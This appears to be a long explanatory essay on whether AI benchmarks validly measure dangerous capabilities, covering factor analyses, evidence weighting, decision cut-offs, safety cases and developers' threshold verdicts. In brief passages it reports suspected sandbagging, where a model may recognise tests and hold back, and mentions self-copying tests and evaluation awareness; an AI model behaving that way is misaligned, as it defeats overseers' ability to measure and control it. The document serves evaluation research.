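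The best-documented misfit comes from their own study. They assigned 12 AI tests to four abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence: reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. One of the reasoning tests was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. According to Kearns, they couldn't get a statistical model with these four abilities to fit the data acceptably. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor, which combined reading and writing with subject knowledge, did fit. Someone who concludes from a high HellaSwag score that an AI model is good at reasoning, as opposed to well read, is relying on a distinction that these tests didn't support.

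### Three factors, one factor or eight

Researchers disagree about how many abilities models have, partly because they tested different models on different tasks:

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three: comprehension, language modelling, reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor and one smaller one |
| Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Eight, from everyday language to graduate-level reasoning |

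The two oldest studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest models that Burnell and colleagues tested came out in January 2023, and Ilić and Gignac collected their scores in March 2024. But the reasons the counts differ still apply.

The findings of three factors and of one general factor conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate, and comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Correlations like these are compatible with a general factor behind all three abilities. Their statistical model also fitted badly, as they had expected with such a small sample, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. Ilić and Gignac found that their 12 tests correlated 0.73 on average, well above the usual figure for people. Their general factor accounted for 66% of the variation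 in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

Maimon and colleagues made the opposite choice and required their factors to be uncorrelated, which can hide a general factor completely. Suppose two hacking tests correlate 0.80 with each other, as do two biology tests, while a hacking test and a biology test correlate 0.48. Two sets of loadings reproduce these correlations exactly:

| | General factor | Hacking-versus-biology factor | Or: hacking factor | Biology factor |
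|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Biology tests | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

For a hacking test and a biology test, the description with a general factor implies a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.48. The description with two separate skills implies 0.85 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.85, which also rounds to 0.48. One analyst could therefore report a strong general ability and another two independent skills, and more data of the same kind would not show who was right.

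The number of factors found also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. A factor's *eigenvalue* is the amount of variation it accounts for, measured in units of one test. In a set of 12 tests, a factor with an eigenvalue of 6 accounts for half of the variation. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and also required the factors to account for 85% of the variation. In small samples, Kaiser's rule can keep factors that reflect only chance. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 factors would pass it. *Parallel analysis* is stricter, because the analyst generates random tables of the same size and keeps only factors with larger eigenvalues than those from the random tables.

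All eight factors reappeared when the researchers removed a random 30% of the models, so they aren't just noise. But some are very weak. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor accounts for at most 14% of the variation in any one test. The researchers also compared their results with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For 13 models, the average of the eight factors correlated 0.73 with the Arena ranking, while a plain average of the test scores did better, at 0.86. The factors may still be useful for describing a model's strengths.

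### Two unrelated skills that correlate 0.73

Tests can also correlate because models improve at everything over time. Imagine that developers release four models a year. Hacking scores rise because developers add more code to the training data, and biology scores rise because they add more scientific papers. Neither skill helps with the other. Each pair of numbers below is one model's hacking score followed by its biology score:

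| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2025 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2026 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

Within any one year, the correlation between hacking and biology scores is zero, because half of the models that are good at hacking are good at biology, and so are half of those that are bad at hacking. But across all 12 models the correlation is 0.73, because old models do badly at both and new models do well at both. The rise in the yearly averages contributes 266.7 to each skill's variance, and the differences within each year contribute 100. Only the yearly rise is common to both skills, so the correlation is 266.7/366.7. Subtracting each year's average from the scores reduces the correlation to zero.

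The subtraction may not reveal the truth, because the same 12 pairs of numbers also fit another account. Models may have a single general ability, which was 30 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 70 in 2026, with each test adding or subtracting 10 for reasons specific to that test. In that case, the analyst has subtracted the general ability itself. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same point about real benchmarks, where strong positive correlations are equally consistent with one capability and with several that improve together.

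Whether a model's skills are separate or depend on one general ability matters for safety. If they are separate, a developer who removes dangerous biology papers from the training data will slow the model's progress in biology without affecting its skill at hacking. If they depend on one general ability, removing the papers may do much less, because a model that gets better at code will also get better at biology.

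### Adjusting for size

Kearns did this kind of subtraction with model size instead of date. He collected the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task, such as recognising sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Scores on any two tasks correlated 0.64 on average. He then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters and subtracted the prediction. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48.

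An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Model size predicted 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusion and is really a stand-in for model size.

That conclusion is too strong. In the invented example the correlation fell to zero, but here three-quarters of it remained. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variation in 19 tasks. Size also accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Kearns could reply that the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Some of the remaining correlation of 0.48 may therefore be due to scale. It could equally be due to a real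 general ability, and these data can't separate the two.

He also proposes a *structured capabilities model*, which combines factor analysis with the finding that larger models tend to score better. Each ability depends on the logarithm of the AI model's size plus a separate deviation, and each score depends on the abilities plus a task-specific error. This analysis finds three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The abilities that appear in the smallest models involve tasks such as counting objects. Sarcasm and everyday causal reasoning appear in larger models, and the ability to follow many steps in sequence appears only in the largest.

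But Kearns both added size and transformed the scores so that they followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line as ability increased. When he only transformed the scores, he got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference to the split.

The evidence on prediction is also thin. Kearns held back one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it. His method had an average error of 1.16, against 1.47 for an established alternative, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, which involves working out when events happened. An analyst can still use his adjustment for model size without accepting the rest. If a hacking benchmark's correlation with a cyber range falls from 0.6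 to 0.1 after that adjustment, the original correlation was mostly due to size.

### No factor of their own, but easier to predict

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models any more, so Zhu adjusts for release date. The data come from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same benchmarks on many companies' models. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had enough scores on 12 benchmarks for 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Only 96 had complete scores.

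Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional writing, operating a computer from the command line and handling bank customers' requests. Zhu ran two tests that researchers accept as evidence of whether these economic benchmarks measure something beyond general test-taking ability.

One test of whether the economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability is whether they form a factor of their own, and they didn't. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, which is 79% of the variation in 12 benchmarks. The next was 0.91, far below the 1.57 that random data would produce, so parallel analysis kept only one factor. The result was the same after Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date.

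If only one factor is extracted, it accounts for 100% of the shared variation by definition. Zhu therefore had to extract three to measure how dominant the leading factor is, though no rule supported that number. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date predicted half of the differences between models on it. Adjusting for date cut the share to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the data don't establish that date affects the share. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points after the adjustment. These percentages depend a lot on the analyst's choices, and the finding that one factor dominates is much more secure than any of them.

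With three factors, the four economic benchmarks did load on the same one. However, a difficult coding benchmark and a test of general knowledge loaded on it more heavily than two of the four, so "economic" would be a questionable name for that factor.

In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11, using either their simple average or three factors. If a single general ability were all that mattered, the three factors shouldn't predict better than the average. With ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, the average left 22.9% of the variation unexplained and the three factors left 19.2%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval, 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points, excludes zero.

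The answer reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs:

| Prediction method | Change in unexplained variation with three factors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | −3.7 |
| Elastic net (also linear) | −3.6 |
| Gradient boosting (trees) | +18 |
| Random forest (trees) | +23 |

The linear methods may deserve more trust, because tree methods need a lot of data and, with 96 models, predicted worse even from the simple average. But Zhu's plan, which fixed the hypotheses before the analysis, didn't specify a method, so ridge regression was chosen after the results were known.

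The structural and predictive results can both be correct because they depend on very different thresholds. Parallel analysis would keep a second factor only if it accounted for more variation than one and a half benchmarks, whereas even a weak second pattern can improve the prediction. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.91, or 8% of the variation, is too weak to count as a factor in a sample of 96 but can still reduce the prediction error by a few points.

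The predictive result also supports a weaker claim than it seems to. Using three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks too, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones. So the leaderboard contains more than one dimension, but the result doesn't show that the extra dimensions relate to economic work. The set also includes two benchmarks from the Terminal-Bench series and two from the τ-Bench series. When Zhu hid one of a pair, three factors allowed the regression to give the other more weight, which a simple average can't do. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks together would have been a sharper test.

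Zhu recommends that benchmark makers run both tests and report which ones a new benchmark passes. The maker of a hacking proxy could do the same, but only with scores from about 100 models on the proxy and on a range of other benchmarks. A developer that has run a private test on five models can't run either test.

### Whether the ability causes the score

All these analyses use correlations, and some theorists think correlations are the wrong basis for validity. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

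The definition handles cases that the correlational approach gets wrong. For the task most closely tied to model size among Kearns's 19, the number of parameters predicted 52% of the variation in scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.72. That is higher than many correlations offered as evidence of convergent validity. Yet parameter count isn't a test of a model's ability, because getting better at a task doesn't add parameters. Similarly, a benchmark with leaked answers might rank models much as a clean one does, but memorization would cause some of the scores.

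The requirement that the attribute exists is harder to meet for general factors. Borsboom (2006) criticises personality researchers who reduce hundreds of test scores to five summary components and then describe those components as biological tendencies that influence behaviour. The researchers used principal components analysis, which calculates each component from the scores. That calculation alone doesn't make a component a cause of the scores, just as a baby's Apgar total doesn't cause its heart rate. The same objection applies to any average of benchmark scores that a company presents as a model's "intelligence".

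Differences across models also don't necessarily show what happens inside one model. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor can cause differences between people without describing a process in any individual. Suppose a general factor accounts for most of the differences among 591 models because some had far larger training budgets than others. It wouldn't follow that training one of those models on hacking would make it any better at biology.

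The usual reply is that the definition is sound but gives researchers no procedure. Psychologists can't raise someone's anxiety by a known amount without changing anything else about them, so patterns of correlation are often the only evidence they have. Those patterns can also count against a causal claim, as they did against academic ambition in Cronbach and Meehl's example. On this view, correlations are fallible evidence about whether the causal relation in the definition holds.

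This reply is much stronger for people than for AI models. A developer can copy a model exactly, train one copy on hacking and the other on an equal amount of unrelated text, and give both the same tests. If the proxy measures hacking skill, the first copy should score higher on new hacking puzzles in an unfamiliar format, and the two should score about the same on biology. If the first copy also scores higher on biology, the proxy is measuring something more general. Because the experiment compares two copies of one model, it avoids the problems that shared ancestry, size and release date cause in the factor studies.

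## Combining the evidence into a verdict

An analyst who has used all four methods may have reviewers' ratings, panel estimates, comparisons with other tests and a factor analysis. Several favourable results can be much weaker evidence than they look if a single flaw could have produced them all. So the analyst needs to record what each result supports, in which direction it is likely to be wrong, and which other results would be wrong for the same reason.

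### One table for all the evidence

For the claim that a Cybench score shows whether a model would help the crime group with its malware, the table might look like this:

| Line of evidence | What it can support | Likely error | Shares the error with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' review of the tasks | The puzzles need skills that real attackers use | Reviewers overlook shortcuts to the flag, so models look stronger | Other benchmarks that reuse the puzzles |
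| Delphi panel | Solving nearly all the puzzles raises the group's success rate from 25% to 40–65% | Members overestimate practical effects, so models look more dangerous | The task review, if the same specialists did both |
| Another set of puzzles | The score isn't specific to one set | Weak tools make models look weaker; leaked solutions make them look stronger | Cybench, if the tools or the source of the puzzles are the same |
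| Cyber range | Models that solve puzzles can also carry out a longer attack | Nobody responds to the intrusion, so models look stronger | Both sets of puzzles |
| Factor analysis | The score reflects hacking and not just general ability | Related models count as separate evidence, so the result looks too certain | Any comparison that uses the same models |
| Trial of people with and without a model | The model changes what people can do | Participants use the model badly, so it looks less helpful | Few of the others |

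The last column comes from the independence check for pairs of evaluations. The column before it shows whether a claim of safety or a claim of danger is at risk. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* treats test scores as typically lower bounds, because a motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of a model than a standard test does. The main exception is leaked answers, which can inflate scores.

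When results conflict, it also matters whether the tests are more likely to overstate or understate the capability. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviews the biology results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Compared with the previous Astra, the model did slightly worse on OpenAI's tests for one danger threshold and slightly better on those for a higher one. Among the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both improvements and regressions, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, which would mean the results understate its ability, but this is a guess.

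If the most likely error makes the model look weaker than it is, one careful study that finds a large improvement counts more against a safety claim than several unimpressive results count for it, so a majority vote would be a poor way to reach a verdict. The analyst should first check whether leaked answers or lenient scoring could explain Sequitur's result.

### Discounting evidence that overlaps

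The formula for correlated judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), also works for evaluations. Five evaluations whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Adding one evaluation with unrelated errors would raise it to about 2.5, so a developer who can add only one more test should choose a different kind.

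Since nobody can measure *r* for a dangerous capability, the analyst has to try several values. The five evaluations count as 2.8 independent evaluations if *r* is 0.2 and as 1.2 if it is 0.8.

The formula also treats evaluations as interchangeable, but a panel and a field trial are not. Working with odds is better when the evidence is mixed. The analyst starts with the odds that the proxy is valid. For each finding, the analyst estimates how many times more likely it would be if the proxy were valid than if it were invalid, then multiplies the odds by that ratio.

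Suppose the odds that Cybench is a valid proxy start even, and three other sets of hacking puzzles rank models much as Cybench does. Each finding alone would raise the odds to 3 to 1. If the findings are independent, together they raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If all three sets draw on the same leaked competition puzzles, the findings repeat the same evidence, and the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%.

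In most real cases, the findings are partly independent. Suppose a valid proxy would agree with each new set 90% of the time, and an invalid one would agree with the first set 30% of the time, for a ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3. An invalid proxy that passes one check probably has a flaw that such checks can't detect, so it is more likely to pass the next. If its chance of agreement rises to 60% for the second set and 75% for the third, those findings add ratios of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. Starting from even odds, the odds that the proxy is valid are then 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%.

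Some of these ratios can come from counts. If an analyst mixes deliberately broken tasks into a review, and reviewers approve 90% of the good tasks and 30% of the broken ones, an approval triples the odds that a task is sound. Other ratios come from asking specialists, and many are just the analyst's guess. The 84% above rests entirely on guesses. Starting from odds of 1 to 4 instead of even odds would lower it to 57%, and using ratios of 2 and 2 instead of 1.5 and 1.2 would raise it to 92%. An analyst who reports 84% without that range overstates how precise the estimate is.

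The same problem arises when people use words for probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the models' actual training processes, and an alignment assessment. Each has a weaker label, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If so, that error could affect several of the claims at once.

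### What each mistake would cost

A probability doesn't tell a developer what to do until someone has compared the costs of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the model costs *pM* on average, and holding it back costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding it back is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

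If the two mistakes cost the same, the cut-off is 50%. If a false alarm costs $10 million in lost sales and a miss costs $190 million in stolen data, the cut-off is 10/(10 + 190), or 5%.

The way an analyst discounts overlapping evidence can decide which side of the cut-off a model falls on. In the invented example of 100 models, 20 could help the crime group, and 1 of the 41 that failed the easy puzzle was among them. So if the puzzle works as the analyst thinks, a model that fails it has a 2.4% chance of having the capability. If the puzzle doesn't work, failing it means nothing, and the chance stays at 20%. Weighting these two figures by the probability that the proxy is valid gives a rough overall estimate:

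| How the three findings relate | Chance that the proxy is valid | Chance that a failing model is dangerous | Below the 5% cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96% | 3.1% | Yes |
| Partly overlapping | 84% | 5.2% | No |
| Repeat one another | 75% | 6.8% | No |

An analyst who wrongly treated the findings as independent would release the model. The table also assumes that a fifth of models have the capability. If three-fifths had it, the figure in the middle row would be 21%.

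The cut-off also depends on the domain. SecureBio argues that in biology, wrongly concluding that a model is safe does far more harm than a false alarm. If it does a thousand times as much harm, the cut-off is about 0.1%, and no evidence from proxies comes close to supporting a claim that strong. A developer in that position should rely on safeguards rather than on an argument that the model is incapable.

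False alarms do more harm in cybersecurity, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Hugging Face, an AI company that reported using AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events within hours, rather than days, of an intrusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters will keep blocking some harmless requests as a precaution.

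The cut-off also depends on the response. Adding a filter is a much less drastic step than cancelling a release, so evidence too weak to justify cancelling may easily justify the filter.

### Three possible verdicts

Because the two mistakes have different costs and different causes, the verdict on a proxy should state which use it is fit for:

| Verdict | What a low score supports | What a high score supports | Evidence needed |
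|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to rule the capability out | The model lacks the capability, for the actors and routes in the claim | Further testing, though the model may be harmless | Any capable model would pass; evaluators got the model's best effort; the scoring accepts correct answers |
| Fit only as a warning | Nothing | Precautions or a more realistic test | The model can't pass from memory or by a shortcut, and the tasks need skills that the harm also needs |
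| Fit for neither | Nothing | Nothing | – |

A proxy can be used to rule out a capability only if it is necessary for that capability. A proxy used as a warning doesn't have to be fully sufficient, because the warning only has to justify a precaution. The less burdensome the precaution, the more false alarms a developer can tolerate.

RepliBench, which tests whether a model can copy itself, is useful only as a warning. A model that passes most of the tasks deserves close attention, even if it might fail to complete them all in sequence. Failing the tasks does not rule out self-copying, because the model may have another way to do it.

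Cybench is also fit only as a warning for the malware claim. The panel's estimate for a model that solves only the easiest puzzle is 27%, close to the 25% baseline, but a low score doesn't rule out that a model can help with malware, because nobody has shown that every model able to do so can also solve the puzzles. Models that solve nearly all the puzzles all trigger the warning, so Cybench can't show which of them is more dangerous.

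BBQ's accuracy score is fit for neither use as a test of bias, because a change in a model's reasoning can raise or lower the score. It might still be a reasonable test of something else, so an analyst who reaches this verdict should say which claim it covers. Otherwise, people may discard a useful benchmark.

### How institutions weigh the evidence

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ranks evidence of biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments rank lowest, followed by tests of models on a computer, then trials that measure whether people do better in a real laboratory with AI. Incidents and near misses rank highest. Demonstrations have no tier because SecureBio regards them as a way of presenting evidence.

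Cost is a large part of SecureBio's case for the second tier. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on each new model costs much less, whereas a trial large enough to be informative costs millions. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies of a drug, which come between theory and clinical trials. It accepts that a poor score can help rule out a risk, provided the evaluators got the model's best performance. SecureBio evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in this argument, but it readily lists the weaknesses of such tests.

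The ranking works less well when studies differ in quality. A small trial can miss a real effect, and SecureBio warns that people may read the result as "no risk" when the trial's design couldn't have detected the risk. The Active Site trial ranks above any benchmark, but its results don't rule out a substantial effect. Even an incident may not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker couldn't have succeeded without AI.

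The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation published in June, sets no standard for judging a particular model. The National Academies state that it contains no formal findings or recommendations. It reports no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities, which it describes as advancing faster than anyone can measure them. It still says the direction of change is clear enough that organisations must strengthen their defences. This is reasonable, because better security is worth having even if the warnings about AI turn out to be exaggerated. The same evidence would be a much weaker basis for banning a model.

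AI companies have to decide whether particular models have crossed a danger threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes what members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agree on so far. They agree that a company should base this decision on several evaluations and other evidence together, because a single result is unlikely to be conclusive. The Forum admits that it is still unclear which combination is enough. Without a rule fixed in advance, a company can call almost any mixture of results consistent with the decision it wanted to make.

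### Putting a confidence level on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in one. They applied an engineering method called Assurance 2.0 to a small part of the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim depends on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and they switch the model off within one more day.

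For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. They also assigned probabilities to four assumptions that connect the claims and their evidence to the conclusion. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave 20% confidence in the conclusion. A more cautious method adds up the probabilities that each claim or assumption is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. The result was below zero, so they rounded it up to 0%.

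Barrett and colleagues then calculated that, for 95% confidence in this part of the argument, each of the seven components would need a probability of 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A complete safety case has many more components, so each would need an even higher probability. They doubt that anyone could reach such probabilities for claims about how people will respond to an attack that nobody has seen yet.

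Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the three claims are independent, which they probably aren't, because the same staff and budget may support all three. Necessary claims that tend to be true together are more likely to hold jointly than multiplication suggests, whereas evaluations that repeat one another provide less support than they seem to. Multiplication gives 43% for the three claims alone, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how the claims are related.

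The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because each uncertain claim that a developer adds lowers the total. A careful argument with 30 explicit steps can therefore score worse than a careless one that omits most of them. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, allow manual adjustments for this, but they advise caution with absolute probabilities and prefer to use them for less critical systems. Barrett and colleagues suggest making the component probabilities reproducible by getting them from a Delphi panel of language models, but these estimates can still be wrong in the same way every time, as the simulated security experts were about ransom payments.

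The method's rule for unresolved doubts is more useful for judging proxies. A claim with an unresolved doubt counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion. Strong results elsewhere can't compensate. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers outside the company look for such doubts, because a developer that wants to show its model is incapable may pick unusually hard proxy tasks. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

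### When a developer can't rule a capability out

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had "Critical" cyber capabilities, based on test results and experts' assessments. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

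OpenAI's announcement required only that the evidence no longer ruled out Astra being able to do either. This standard makes sense when a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm, and it gives the developer a reason to improve its tests, since better evidence is the only way to avoid the precautions. But a developer with poor tests could never rule anything out, and a warning attached to every model would soon mean little. thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its safety summary for that model, can't rule out various thresholds either.

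OpenAI took precautions because it couldn't show that a capability was absent, but Anthropic accepted a persistent weakness as sufficient evidence of absence for its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold because it could not functionally replace rare expert talent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion three weeks later, partly because the newer model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying.

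Anthropic's argument depends on the weakness being a real bottleneck, so it is stronger for a novice working alone than for a team of specialists who can correct the model. In a test of the later Mythos 5.2, teams used the model to plan work on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's finding that no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and that the model judged novelty badly. But 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that it is unclear what score would have triggered the threshold. That is a serious gap, because readers can't tell how close the model came.

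The choice of standard matters most for borderline results. Anthropic supported its verdict on AI research for Opus 5.5 partly with internal measures that didn't show AI doubling the pace of development over a sustained period. According to thezvi, METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3. The estimate is for a more advanced internal model than Mythos 5.2, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. But a range that extends to 3 doesn't rule out a doubling, and that would be enough to trigger precautions under the standard OpenAI used in August.

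### When to reopen the verdict

A verdict should name the models, tools and tasks it rests on, so that people can tell when it no longer applies. A finding that a model doesn't help people may be obsolete by the next release. But as a reader of SecureBio's post pointed out, if one model measurably helps people, a more capable successor presumably will too, so nobody has to repeat the trial to establish the danger.

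Saturation is usually the easiest sign to spot that a verdict needs revisiting. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 it considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells its own testing, so it benefits if customers believe this. A saturated benchmark can't distinguish between the strongest models, but it may still show that a small, cheap model lacks a skill. The analyst should therefore withdraw the verdict for models that score at the ceiling, but can keep it for the rest.

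**A new class of model** can undermine a proxy before scores reach the ceiling. An analyst who validated a test on chatbots should reopen the verdict when developers release agents that run commands themselves, as RAND's two results with novice hackers showed. A rise in the share of capable models can also undermine a proxy. When a developer revises a threshold, a proxy that was adequate for the old wording needs checking against the new one. Anthropic has revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

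How a failed audit affects the verdict should depend on the kind of error it found. If the tests reject correct answers, a low score no longer rules out the capability, but a high score is at least as worrying as before, because the model reached it despite the faults. Tests that accept wrong answers have the opposite effect. Suppose an audit's findings are four times as likely if the proxy is invalid as if it is valid. The odds that the proxy is valid then fall from 5.4 to 1 to 1.35 to 1, which lowers the probability from 84% to 57%.

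An incident can also prompt evaluators to reconsider a verdict. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

A field trial that conflicts with the proxy is the most informative trigger, but it is easy to overreact to. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. The Active Site trial then found no significant effect on completing the laboratory work. An analyst who had treated good written protocols as proof that novices could produce a virus should withdraw that claim. The protocol test can still serve as a warning, because the trial didn't exclude a real benefit.

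The trial can also help repair the proxy. SecureBio suggests reading participants' conversations with the models, finding where a model's advice led to failure, and checking whether a benchmark contains a task that tests the same step. If newer models get that step right on the benchmark, the analyst has a specific reason to think the trial's result is out of date, and knows which step to test first in a repeat trial.
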